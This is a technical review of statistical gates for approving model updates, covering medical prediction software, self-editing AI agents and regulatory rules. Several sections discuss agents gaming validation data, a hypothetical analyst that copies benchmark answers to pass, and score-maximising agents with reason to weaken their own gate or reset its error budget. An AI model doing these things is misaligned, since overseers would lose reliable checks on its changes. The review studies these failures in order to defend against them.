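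A later method keeps the original model in use and continually adjusts its predictions. In *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) combine the original model's scores with those of a regularly retrained model, if the developer chooses to include one. The method uses Bayes' rule to update the combination's weights after each patient's outcome becomes known. The prior starts close to the original model, so the weights move away from it only with evidence.

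The safety measure is the average increase in prediction error compared with never changing the original. Its upper bound is of the order

(d / T) × log(1 + T / d)

where T is the number of patients and d the number of weights. With three weights, going from 500 to 5,000 patients shrinks this quantity by a factor of about seven. The developer picks a prior that keeps the bound within a non-inferiority margin. Although the method uses Bayes' rule, the bound holds for every possible sequence of patients, even if the model's assumptions are false or an adversary chooses the data. It is therefore closer to a set-based guarantee than to a posterior one. The original model also remains the reference throughout, so the permitted loss doesn't grow with each update.

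Feng and colleagues tested the method on about 108,000 hospital admissions in San Francisco between 2012 and 2020, using it to predict which patients would be diagnosed with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They measured the AUC, the probability that a program ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The original model had an average AUC of 0.904, and combining it with a retrained model raised the average to 0.924. Retraining alone achieved an equally good AUC, but its probabilities were less accurate and it had no guarantee.

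The bound covers only average performance. In simulations where the retrained model suddenly deteriorated, the combined program got worse before it recovered, and the bound did not protect patients during that period. The program could also perform worse for a minority group indefinitely unless the developer runs a separate copy of the method for that group. The bound grows with the number of weights, so it may be too loose to be useful when many variables are combined. The method needs the true outcome for each patient, which is hard to establish if the program's own predictions influence the diagnosis or treatment.

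### BRIDGE and the share of false improvements

In *BRIDGE* (October 2026), Sunaryono returns to yes-or-no approval and measures how many approved updates are "false improvements", meaning they do no better than the current model on separate reference data. A tie therefore counts as an error.

The default version of BRIDGE compares 173 ways of changing a model's decision threshold or combining it with other models. It divides 1,800 labelled cases into three parts, chooses the best change using two of them and tests it on the third, then repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. It resamples the pooled results 20,000 times and approves the update if the gain exceeds 0.5 percentage points in at least 95% of the samples. Because this margin requires a gain, whereas a non-inferiority margin allows a small loss, a series of correct approvals can't cause the slow decline that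 Feng, Emerson and Simon studied.

On 11 new datasets, approving every update that looked better gave 19.1% false improvements, while BRIDGE gave 1.1%. In 1,400 independent synthetic tasks, the rates were 20.7% and 1.7%, with a 95% upper limit of 3.56% for BRIDGE. BRIDGE also rejected many good updates. On the 11 datasets, it approved 25 updates that gained more than the margin per 100 decisions, compared with 60 under the simple rule.

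The clinical evaluation used existing records for 12 tasks from six sources, such as predicting deaths in intensive care and detecting signs of cancer in mammograms. Sunaryono ran each task 200 times and scored the updates by net benefit, counting one correctly flagged patient as worth four false alarms. The simple rule's false improvement rate was 20.0%, while BRIDGE approved 1,199 updates with no false improvements. This evidence is weaker than the number of updates suggests, because all of the simple rule's false improvements came from two US health surveys and the difference between the rules is not statistically significant when the six sources are the unit of analysis (p = 0.17). An earlier run on the same tasks with a different performance measure also failed one of the study's criteria.

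A simpler method, setting aside part of the data to test the chosen update, also worked. In the clinical tasks, it too had no false improvements, but it approved 41 to 46 updates per 100 decisions, compared with 50 for BRIDGE. Some of the clinical gain came from correcting a decision threshold that had not been set for this purpose. Per 1,000 patients, the approved updates found 91 more true cases but raised 197 more false alarms, increasing the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386. This is an improvement if finding one true case matters as much as avoiding four false alarms.

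Sunaryono tested each decision separately and left a bound for a series of updates to one model as future work. If 1.7% of approvals are false and the errors are independent, a model that goes through 20 approved updates has a 29% chance of including at least one false improvement. At the upper limit of 3.56%, the chance is 52%.

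## Statistical gates for agents that edit themselves

A medical software company might submit an update every month, but an AI agent that edits itself can propose dozens in a single run, with nobody reviewing them. Such an agent usually combines a language model with fixed weights and a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and code that determine how the agent uses the model. In each round, a proposer (often another language model) suggests a change to the harness. A gate then compares the changed agent with the current one on a set of validation tasks and accepts or rejects the change. An accepted version becomes the baseline for the next round.

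According to *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), nearly all agents that edit themselves use a greedy gate, which accepts any change that raises the validation score. Suppose a change makes no real difference, but the old and new versions get different results on ten of the validation tasks. The new version has a 38% chance of winning more than five of the ten by luck. Over 30 such changes, the greedy gate would accept about 11.

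### Evidence as a bet

PACE replaces the greedy rule with an imaginary bet. It runs both versions on the same tasks and ignores any task that both get right or both get wrong. The new version wins each remaining, decisive task that it gets right and loses each one that it gets wrong. The gate starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes half its current wealth on the new version before each decisive task, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The gate accepts the change if the wealth reaches 20.

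Suppose the new version wins twice, loses once and then wins eight times in a row. The wealth goes

1 → 1.5 → 2.25 → 1.13 → 1.69 → 2.53 → 3.80 → 5.70 → 8.54 → 12.8 → 19.2 → 28.8

and the gate accepts the change after 11 decisive tasks. Without the loss, eight would have been enough.

If the new version is no better than the old one, it wins a decisive task with probability at most one half. The average multiplier is then at most ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1, so the wealth doesn't grow on average. This makes the wealth an e-value, a nonnegative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the update is unacceptable. By Ville's inequality, which Bengio and colleagues used for their guardrail, the wealth then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit covers the whole process, so the test is anytime-valid, meaning the gate can check the wealth after every task and stop at any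 point.

Ordinary tests don't allow repeated checks. Suppose a gate checks the results after 5, 8 and 11 decisive tasks, and accepts the change if the new version has won at least 5, 7 or 9 of them, respectively. A version that is exactly as good as the old one has less than a 4% chance of passing each check, but a 6.3% chance of passing at least one. More checks would raise that chance further.

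The size of the bet affects which improvements the gate can detect. When each bet is half the wealth, the wealth tends to grow only if the new version wins more than 63% of decisive tasks. A version that wins 60% is a real improvement, but PACE will reject it more often than not. Smaller bets can detect smaller improvements, but they build up evidence more slowly when the improvement is large.

### Four gates and the errors they limit

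Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe a gate called SGM. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. SGM replaces the proof with a statistical test and limits the probability of even one false acceptance in the whole run, counting any change that brings no improvement as false. One of its schedules gives the kth test the error level

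α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

These levels add up to δ, so the chance of at least one error is at most δ. If δ is 5%, the first test has a level of 2.5% and the tenth has a level of 0.045%. The bound holds even though earlier decisions influence later proposals, as long as each test is valid given everything that happened before it.

SEA, which Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, developed at the bank JPMorgan Chase, also spreads a budget over an unlimited series of tests. Its levels are

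δ_k = δ / (3.39 × k × log²(k + 1))

Sengupta points out that a similar formula with the constant 2 instead of 3.39 would exceed the budget by 69%, turning a 5% limit into about 8.5%. SEA's gate also allows a small loss and subtracts an allowance for how far the edit shifts the distribution of results. Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantee holds when the agent generates both the proposals and the data. The live coding tests of SEA omitted this gate to save time, so their improved results don't show how well it works.

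PACE limits the error in each round separately, so the risk builds up over a run, as it does when a developer tests 20 medical updates at 5% each. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't cover the whole run, but argues that correcting across rounds would be too cautious. In *Evidence-Gated Research*, Guo (2026) simulated runs of 500 rounds in which every candidate was unacceptable. A test that was valid for each candidate but not corrected across rounds accepted at least one in 99.9% of runs.

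Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) propose a gate called TRUST in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*. TRUST limits the expected share of acceptances that are false, which is the false discovery rate from the previous section, whereas SGM and SEA aim to control the family-wise error rate.

The table compares the tenth test under each gate. SGM, PACE and SEA have an error level of 5%, either for the whole run or for each round. TRUST has a budget of 30%, spread equally over 30 rounds. The last column shows how many decisive tasks in a row the new version would have to win if every gate used PACE's bet.

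| Gate | Error it limits | Level of the tenth test | Straight wins needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGM | Any false acceptance in the run | 0.045% | 19 |
| SEA | Any false acceptance in an unlimited series | 0.026% | 21 |
| PACE | A false acceptance in this round | 5% | 8 |
| TRUST, no earlier acceptances | Share of acceptances that are false | 1% | 12 |
| TRUST, four earlier acceptances | Share of acceptances that are false | 5% | 8 |

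### How TRUST spends its budget

TRUST starts with a total error budget q. Let B_t be the budget left before round t, R_{t−1} the number of changes accepted so far, and ρ_t the fraction of the remaining budget to use now. Apart from an upper cap, the error level for the round is

α_t = ρ_t × B_t × (R_{t−1} + 1)

and the gate accepts the change if its e-value reaches 1/α_t. Whatever the verdict, the round costs

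c_t = α_t / (R_{t−1} + 1), so B_{t+1} = B_t − c_t

A budget of 30% split equally over 30 rounds gives each round one percentage point. The first change needs an e-value of 100. The threshold falls to 50 after one acceptance and to 20 after four.

The guarantee follows from the formula for c_t. A false acceptance in round t has probability at most α_t. If one occurs, the run ends with at least R_{t−1} + 1 acceptances, so the error adds at most 1/(R_{t−1} + 1) to the final share of false acceptances. Its average contribution is therefore at most c_t, and the c_t values never add up to more than q.

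A language model chooses ρ_t after reading the proposed change and the results of earlier rounds. It can give a promising change a larger part of the budget, so that change needs less evidence. A poor choice wastes budget but can't break the guarantee, because the model chooses before the new results arrive. In one comparison, the final score was 44.9% with this guidance and 43.8% with equal spending, a difference smaller than either score's standard error.

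TRUST counts an acceptance as false only if the change lowers expected performance by at least a margin ε, which Gao and colleagues set at 10 percentage points. A change that ties with the current version on every task therefore gains evidence for acceptance with each task. Because smaller losses do not count, performance can decline gradually over a run with no false acceptances. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this kind of decline in medical software.

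### PACE and SGM in their own tests

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 language models while another model edited their prompts. In one experiment, the starting prompt for school maths problems contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. The gate used 40 validation problems, and another 120 tested whether each accepted change had helped. Across two model sizes with five runs each, the greedy gate accepted 3.0 to 3.4 changes per run, and 30–42% of these acceptances were false. PACE removed the harmful instruction in every run and accepted no other changes. It also needed about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early.

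There were no false acceptances in five runs, but the true error rate could still be as high as 45% of runs. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did equally well, so the experiment is better evidence for testing in general than for e-values. When a milder instruction left less to improve, PACE gained 14 points and the greedy gate gained 18.

In a second experiment, no large improvement was available, and the models answered with some randomness. The greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, 72–100% of these acceptances were false, and the smallest model lost about 5 points of accuracy. PACE accepted at most one change in three runs of each model.

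Wu and colleagues tested SGM on a numerical problem where they could calculate the true effect of every change. In 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds, a rule based on only eight tasks made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of runs, while SGM made none. SGM also reached a slightly higher final success rate (77.7% against 75.8%), but it used almost nine times as many evaluations. A gate that tested every change at the 5% level, without a shared error budget, did just as well with fewer evaluations.

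In another simulation, the shared budget reduced the proportion of runs with a false acceptance from 3.4–4.0% to 0.15–0.20%, but SGM ended with lower performance in all four settings. Almost all of the reduction came from runs whose only errors were accepting changes with no effect, so the stricter gate had little harm to prevent.

Some loss of real improvements is unavoidable. For a change that wins 55% of decisive tasks, SGM's tenth test had a 4.6% chance of accepting it with at most 512 observations. No test with the same error level and amount of data could exceed 14.6%. Wu and colleagues prove that, when the tests' error levels have a finite sum and each test's data can provide only limited evidence, an endless run will accept only finitely many changes. The proof doesn't give a useful estimate of when the acceptances stop.

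### The TRUST experiment

Gao and colleagues compared the gates on three benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that require several documents), DROP (reading combined with arithmetic), and APPS (programming problems). They ran each benchmark with two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, for 30 rounds with five random seeds. They gave the gates 200 validation examples per benchmark and measured the results on 300 separate examples. The table averages the results across the six combinations of benchmark and model.

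| Gate | Final gain, points | False acceptances | Improving changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.11% | 8% |
| SGM, Bernstein test | 0 | None accepted | 0% |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% |

TRUST's false acceptance rate was far below the greedy gate's but nearly the same as PACE's. The reported averages and standard errors imply that only two of TRUST's 30 runs contained a false acceptance, compared with one of PACE's.

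The differences in final gain are also modest. If the runs are independent, TRUST's lead over the greedy gate is about 1.3 standard errors and its lead over PACE about 2.6. The greedy gate gained more than TRUST in two of the six settings, even though nearly half of its acceptances were false. It accepted about half of the real improvements, which largely made up for its mistakes. But its progress was less steady, with the largest fall in performance within a run averaging 5.0 points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST.

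The version of SGM that uses the Bernstein concentration inequality accepted nothing, and the version that uses Hoeffding's inequality accepted three changes in all 30 runs. With 200 examples and an error level of 2.5%, the Hoeffding formula in Wu and colleagues' work requires an observed gain of more than 19 points. At the error level of the tenth test, the gain has to exceed 28 points, which few single edits to a prompt or tool achieve.

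The measured rates include every accepted change that failed to improve the test score, whereas the theorem behind TRUST covers only losses of at least 10 points and allows these to make up 30% of acceptances on average. The 2.78% rate is therefore an experimental result that the theorem doesn't guarantee. TRUST's margin also made its test easier to pass than those of PACE and SGM, which both require evidence of an actual improvement.

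### When the proposer has seen the test

A self-editing agent often learns from its validation results. If the proposer sees which examples the agent failed, it can write a prompt that handles those examples and little else. The next validation score then overstates the improvement, even if nobody intended to cheat.

Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, study agents that analyse data and make decisions, such as whether a new drug product is equivalent to an existing one. In an extreme case they describe, an updated agent could copy a sound method's decisions on every test case stored in the benchmark and approve everything else. It would pass the benchmark every time but approve every unacceptable product in new data.

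Guo measured a milder version of the problem. Every candidate was unacceptable, and the gate required an e-value of 20. When the researcher fixed the candidate before opening the decision data, it passed in 0.052% of 100,000 trials. When the proposer used those data to choose the best of 64 variants and the gate reused them, the rate rose to 3.802%. Testing the chosen variant on fresh data instead lowered the rate to 0.063%. Even the highest rate is below the 5% that a threshold of 20 allows, because this test was very cautious. A less cautious test would start closer to 5%, so reusing the data could more easily push it over that limit.

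SGM and Evidence-Gated Research therefore fix each candidate before collecting the data used to decide whether to accept it. Wu and colleagues show that a gate can reuse the same pool of examples if it draws a new random sample after fixing the candidate. But the test then measures improvement only on that pool. An agent that has learned the pool's examples does perform better on them, so the gate can correctly detect an improvement that doesn't carry over to future tasks.

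TRUST reuses its validation examples and tries to correct for the resulting optimism. It converts the difference D between the two versions' scores into Y = (1 + D)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. With a 10-point margin, an unacceptable change has an average Y of at most 0.45. The gate multiplies its e-value by

1 + η(Y − u)/u, where u = 0.45 + ζβ

after each example. Here η is the fraction of wealth at stake, ζ is the probability that an earlier example will come up again, and β is an allowance for the optimism that reuse causes. In the main experiment β was 0.01. Once the gate has used all 200 examples, ζ is 1 and u is 0.46, which allows for familiar examples to flatter a change by two percentage points. If a change really costs 10 points but appears to cost only 5 on familiar examples, the allowance is too small and the guarantee no longer applies.

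Gao and colleagues leave open how to choose β from data. On HotpotQA with the DeepSeek model, the share of false acceptances was 23.3% with no correction, 10% with β at 0.01 and zero with β at 0.03. The final gain was highest with β at 0.01. They obtained these rates by scoring the accepted changes on the 300 test examples. An operator with that many unused examples could give them to the gate instead, which would reduce the need for a correction. The right β also depends on how much the proposer learns from each round, so a value that works for one proposer may be too small for another.

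### An alarm in every run

An e-value is reliable only if its odds are fair when nothing has changed. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested this assumption on a monitor for forecasting systems. The monitor tracked a program that continually corrected a fixed model's forecasts, rather than comparing two agents. It bet against the hypothesis that the program's error scores were exchangeable, meaning that every ordering was equally likely. When its wealth reached 20, it raised an alarm, and in the full version of the system the program then adapted faster.

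The researchers replayed five recorded data streams, including weather, electricity use and road traffic. They tested each stream with three forecasting models, three versions of the system and three random seeds, making 135 runs. The monitor raised alarms in all of them. If the scores had been exchangeable, a 5% alarm rate would have produced alarms in about 7 runs.

The same code raised alarms in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial scores that were exchangeable, so the code alone did not cause the alarms. The assumption failed because the real scores depended on one another, partly because consecutive 96-step forecasts shared 95 time steps. The correcting program also created dependence. When Han and Qu ran the full system on artificial data whose underlying pattern did not change, it still raised alarms in all 60 runs.

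On the weather stream, the monitor's alarms made the errors much worse. During one period of large errors, they repeatedly caused the program to adapt faster. With one forecasting model, this made the worst error about 12 times as large as it was without the monitor. With the other two, the errors grew so large that the researchers had to stop all six runs.

A gate that compares two agents can use a weaker assumption than exchangeability. It need only assume that, given all the results so far, the odds on the next task do not favour an unacceptable change. Drawing fresh tasks at random after fixing the change meets this condition. Taking tasks from a live log may not, because similar requests often arrive together.

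Guo found that an unacceptable candidate passed 72.8% of the time when observations within a cluster had a correlation of 0.95 and the test treated them as separate evidence. Combining each cluster into a single observation reduced this to 1.3%. Counting 30 scenarios repeated ten times each as 300 trials creates the same problem, and an anytime-valid test doesn't solve it.

### Limits on what the agent can become

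Validation data can also become inadequate when the agent has too many ways to fit them. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies when self-modification preserves a distribution-free learning guarantee. Under such a guarantee, a learner with enough independent examples will probably perform nearly as well as the best model in its family, whatever process generates the examples.

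The answer depends on the family's capacity. The standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For instance, the family of rules that classify points on a line by the sign of a polynomial of degree d has a VC dimension of d + 1. If an agent may raise the degree whenever this improves its fit to the data, its capacity can grow without limit.

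Wang and colleagues prove that the learning guarantee still holds if and only if the union of all model families the agent could reach has bounded capacity. Limiting each family separately isn't enough. A family with only one model has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that can move to any such family can reach every possible model.

They propose a gate with two requirements. The new family of models must lie inside a larger family that was fixed before anyone looked at the validation data, and the new model must reduce the validation error by more than 2ε_V + τ. τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting, and ε_V bounds how far the validation error can be from the true error for every model in the fixed family at once. Because this bound covers the whole family, the gate can reuse the same validation data for any number of proposals. Petrik and colleagues' uncertainty sets permit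 unlimited searching for a similar reason.

This protection requires a lot of data. Apart from a constant factor, ε_V is

√( (K + log(1/δ)) / n )

where K is the limit on capacity and n is the number of validation examples. With 200 examples, a capacity of 10 and δ at 5%, ε_V is about 0.25, so the error rate would have to fall by more than 50 points.

Real agents can have far more capacity than that. Suppose the agent can change only a prompt of 100 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes), drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible prompts is finite, which limits the VC dimension to about 1,560. But reducing ε_V to 5 percentage points would take more than 600,000 examples, ignoring the constant. If the agent can also write code and store memories of any length, its capacity may have no limit.

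The theorem assumes independent examples from a fixed distribution and concerns guarantees that hold for every such distribution. An agent with unlimited capacity may still do well on its actual tasks, but this kind of theory can't guarantee this.

### Keeping the gate out of reach

An agent that can edit its own code may also be able to edit the gate. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent maximising its score can have a reason to weaken the gate. Their guarantee therefore requires the gate to stay fixed, or any change to it to preserve the limit on capacity. They don't claim to have solved the problem of who checks the rule for changing the gate.

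SGM places the evaluator, the confirmation data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that candidate changes can't rewrite. The record must also survive crashes and restarts, because if a restart resets the test number to one, the agent gets its original budget again.

### Benchmark scores in place of safety

The experiments with SGM, PACE and TRUST used task scores as a proxy for safety, and a false acceptance was an accepted change that failed to improve the score. An edit that helps an agent solve more programming problems could also make it delete files without permission. A gate that tests only the benchmark score would accept this edit even when working as designed, because the score doesn't measure that harm.

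Evidence-Gated Research widens the requirement to an improvement in every environment on a stated list. It calculates an e-value for each environment and uses the smallest, so one weak result is enough to block a change. In a simulation where some changes helped in the development environment but hurt in a second one, a gate that tested only the development environment had a false acceptance rate of 62%, while the gate that tested both had no false acceptances in 5,000 runs. The method combines a set-based requirement with a frequentist test, but the list still has to include the environment that matters.

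Sun and colleagues instead test for a specific harm, an AI analyst approving something it should reject, such as a drug product that isn't equivalent to the original. Before each update, their gate simulates new data in which rejection is the correct answer and computes an upper confidence bound on the false approval rate in every listed scenario. The update passes only if all the bounds are at most 4.52%. The chance of ever deploying a version whose false approval rate exceeds this limit in a listed scenario is at most 0.5%, however many updates the developer proposes. Together, these limits keep the chance of a false approval in any later study covered by the scenarios at or below 5%.

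In the experiments, the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates to each of two analysts, one for drug equivalence studies and one for product experiments. Validation kept their false approval rates at or below 4.5% and 4.4%, compared with rates as high as 9.8% and 18.3% without it. The validated analysts kept 82% and 96% of the ability to detect true effects that the best choice of valid updates would have given them.

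This gate avoids reusing data because a simulator can produce new cases for every update, with correct answers known in advance. To test for harmful actions such as deleting files in the same way, an operator would need a reliable method of recognising them and enough new situations in which they could occur.

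## What regulators ask for and what an auditor could check

The developer of a self-editing agent usually controls the gate, the test data and the record of failed attempts. A regulator starts with none of these and has to decide what to demand from the developer. Few regulations specify a definition of safety, but the tests and documents they require usually fit one definition better than the others.

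### Medical devices that change after approval

A US manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Under a December 2022 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a plan for future changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes what the plan should contain for devices that use AI. FDA finalised this guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance isn't binding, but departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device illegal to sell.

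A plan has three parts: a list of specific changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA asks manufacturers to fix the performance measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. They should also be sequestered, meaning that the software's developers have no access to them.

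If a change fails its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer has to record the failure and leave the change out. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that a change that can't meet the plan's criteria needs a new submission. But the manufacturer may repeat the test if an investigation finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan itself. If a manufacturer could always find such an explanation, one repeat test on fresh data would raise an unacceptable change's chance of passing from 5% to almost 10%. An auditor should therefore ask for the investigation as well as the final result.

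In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer wants to retrain software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, in order to reduce false alarms. The manufacturer has to show that the new version significantly reduces them and that its sensitivity is no more than a non-inferiority margin below the original device's.

This is closest to the frequentist definition, because the safeguard is a testing procedure that the manufacturer fixes before seeing the results. But FDA's recommendations on performance evaluation don't set an error level. The manufacturer proposes a statistical plan, and FDA decides whether it is good enough. FDA also asks which high-risk subgroups the manufacturer will test, which adds a small set-based element.

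### Twenty changes under one plan

The guidance does more to prevent gradual decline than to limit accumulated testing errors. Under it, manufacturers should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. This resembles the rules that did well in Feng, Emerson and Simon's simulations, although those rules compared an update with every earlier approved version. In the alarm example, the margin is always measured from the original device, so ten correct approvals can't let performance fall by ten margins.

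Similarly, when a manufacturer seeks clearance by comparing a new device with an older one, the law requires the comparison to use the older device as it was before any changes under its plan. But if FDA clears a changed version in a later submission, that version can become the reference for the next device, and a slow decline could continue from there.

The recommendations on performance evaluation do not limit the probability of at least one false approval over a series of changes. The assessment of benefits and risks has to cover the cumulative impact of all the planned changes, but this means their combined effect on the device, not the accumulation of testing errors. A manufacturer that tests 20 unacceptable changes at the 5% level has a 64% chance of approving at least one. FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes in a plan, but one of those changes could be retraining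 that recurs every month.

The guidance also allows for reusing the same test data. FDA asks how the manufacturer will avoid learning too much from earlier results, but doesn't specify a method.

Plans are harder to write for generative AI, because the planned changes have to be specific enough to test. Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, lists open questions about mental-health devices that use generative AI, including how specific the planned changes can be and what limits automatic updates need.

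### A Bayesian draft for drug trials

FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) is a draft about drugs and biological products such as vaccines, not about AI. It is relevant here because it describes how a regulator might review a posterior guarantee. A trial succeeds if

Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial, and c is the required posterior probability. If d were an update's gain over the baseline, a were zero and c were 95%, this would be almost exactly the posterior guarantee used so far.

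The FDA describes several ways to choose a and c. One is to calibrate them so that the trial has a low frequentist error rate, typically 2.5%. Another is to interpret the posterior probability directly, which requires a prior that accurately summarises the existing evidence. A third is to weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one.

Viele (2026) says in *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026* that most Bayesian trials at FDA so far have used calibration, which gives a threshold c of about 97.5% in a simple trial with an uninformative prior. Calibration causes problems when the prior includes outside evidence, because the error rate then depends on how well that evidence matches the new trial. The highest error rate tends to be large, but it occurs under conditions that the outside evidence suggests are unlikely.

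In the failure-rate example, calibration can cancel the effect of the prior. With a Beta(1, 299) prior and c at 95%, an update passes without any trials, so one that fails just over 1% of the time is always approved. Reducing the chance of approving such an update to 5% would require raising c to about 99.75%. The update would then need 299 clean trials, the same number as under the frequentist rule.

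This protects the public if the prior only expresses confidence. But if it summarises 298 real trials of a nearly identical version, the developer has to repeat work already done. FDA accepts that some trials don't need calibration, and it has accepted evidence from earlier trials as part of a Bayesian analysis. In 2022, it approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection, after a final trial whose analysis included data from an earlier trial of the same product.

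### How FDA would review a prior

Sponsors, the companies or institutions that run trials, should specify and justify the prior in the trial protocol. If the prior uses outside evidence, FDA asks where it came from, why it is relevant and how much it influences the result. Simulations should show what happens if the new data conflict with the prior, including when the drug has no effect. FDA also suggests that a sceptical prior may be appropriate if several closely related drugs have failed. The same reasoning would also apply to a software developer whose earlier updates mostly failed.

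For a trial that isn't calibrated, FDA distinguishes the analysis prior, which determines the verdict, from design priors, which generate the simulated environments. Sponsors can use several design priors to check how often a positive verdict would be correct if the analysis prior were wrong. The assessor who wrongly believed that good and bad updates were equally common in the queue of 1,000 could have used a design prior with the true shares to find that almost half of the approvals were bad.

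Reviewers must also be able to repeat the calculation. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) lists the draft's expectations, including documented code, software versions and the seed numbers needed to reproduce the same samples in analyses that use random sampling.

Agreeing on the prior may be harder than checking the calculation. Viele points out that the draft doesn't explain how the FDA would hold two sponsors to the same standard when experts have different beliefs. A sponsor also needs to know that a new reviewer won't reject a prior that the previous one accepted, unless there is new evidence.

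Calibration has critics too. Ji says its exact effect on Bayesian decisions is unclear and cites the statistician Frank Harrell, who argues that combining the two frameworks creates confusion. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, was also unenthusiastic about the draft listing calibration as the first option. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the biotechnology industry group BIO asked FDA to clarify when it expects calibration and not to require more documentation for Bayesian trials than for traditional ones.

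### European rules for modified AI

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. This process is called conformity assessment. A new assessment is required after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications. This exception is similar to the FDA's change control plans.

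The Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand. It doesn't specify a number or what the probability should refer to. A provider could set a limit on a confidence bound or on a posterior probability, so the Act is compatible with both definitions. Requiring thresholds to be defined beforehand makes it somewhat closer to the frequentist one.

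These obligations were due to apply from August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as toys and lifts.

General-purpose models, such as large language models, have separate rules and a voluntary Code of Practice from 2025. The Code lets a developer do less testing for a particular risk if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. For instance, the developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk. The comparison has three main conditions:

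- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark of dangerous capability, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- The developer knows of no other difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, that could increase the risk.

The Code's requirement is closest to the set-based definition, since the new model has to pass on every benchmark and in every foreseeable scenario. But the developer largely determines which benchmarks and scenarios are included, and the Code attaches no probability to the comparison.

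Short benchmarks can easily miss an increase in capability. Suppose the reference model answers 40% of 200 questions correctly, while the new model's true rate is 45%. If the two results are independent, the new model has about a 17% chance of scoring no higher than the old one. A limit on the upper confidence bound of the difference would be more demanding, because a short benchmark would make the limit harder to meet.

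### Collisions that a car must avoid

UN Regulation No. 157 provides a more exact set. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on motorways. One of its rules concerns a slower vehicle that moves into the car's lane. The system has to avoid a collision if the other vehicle keeps a constant speed, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and

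TTC > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

TTC is the time to collision, in seconds, if neither vehicle changes speed. The measurement starts when the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The difference in speed, v, is in metres per second. The first term on the right is the time to collision a car needs to match the other vehicle's speed by braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allow for a delay.

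If the car is travelling 10 metres per second faster than the other vehicle, the time to collision has to exceed 1.18 seconds, a gap of 11.8 metres. At a difference of 20 metres per second, the gap has to exceed about 40 metres. Every cut-in with a larger gap that also meets the other two conditions belongs to Ξ, and the system has to avoid a collision in every such cut-in.

The rule has no error level and no baseline. A software update has to meet the same standard as the version it replaces, so a series of correct approvals can't reduce safety within the set, though it could still do so outside the set. At a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the rule doesn't prohibit a collision with a vehicle that cuts in 11 metres ahead, even if the previous software would have avoided it. The regulation also has a broader requirement to avoid reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions,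 but that is harder to turn into an exact test.

An authority can run only a limited number of cut-in tests on a track. One collision is enough to show that the system breaks the rule, but passing every test doesn't show that it will avoid every collision in the set. To establish that, the authority also needs simulations and an explanation of why the system should behave the same way between the tested cases.

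### What the auditor needs

| | Frequentist | Posterior | Set-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and data | Protocol dated before the test, all results, log of every attempt | Prior and its justification, likelihood, all data | Exact description of the set, evidence that covers all of it |
| What the auditor can recompute | Confidence limits, and error rates in simulated environments | Posterior probability, also under other priors | Performance in any case in the set, and sometimes the worst case |
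| What later experience can refute | The error rate, after many decisions | The stated probabilities, after many approvals | The safety claim, after one failure inside the set |
| How a developer could game it | Hide failed attempts or reuse test data | Choose the prior or model after seeing the data | Leave difficult cases out of the set |

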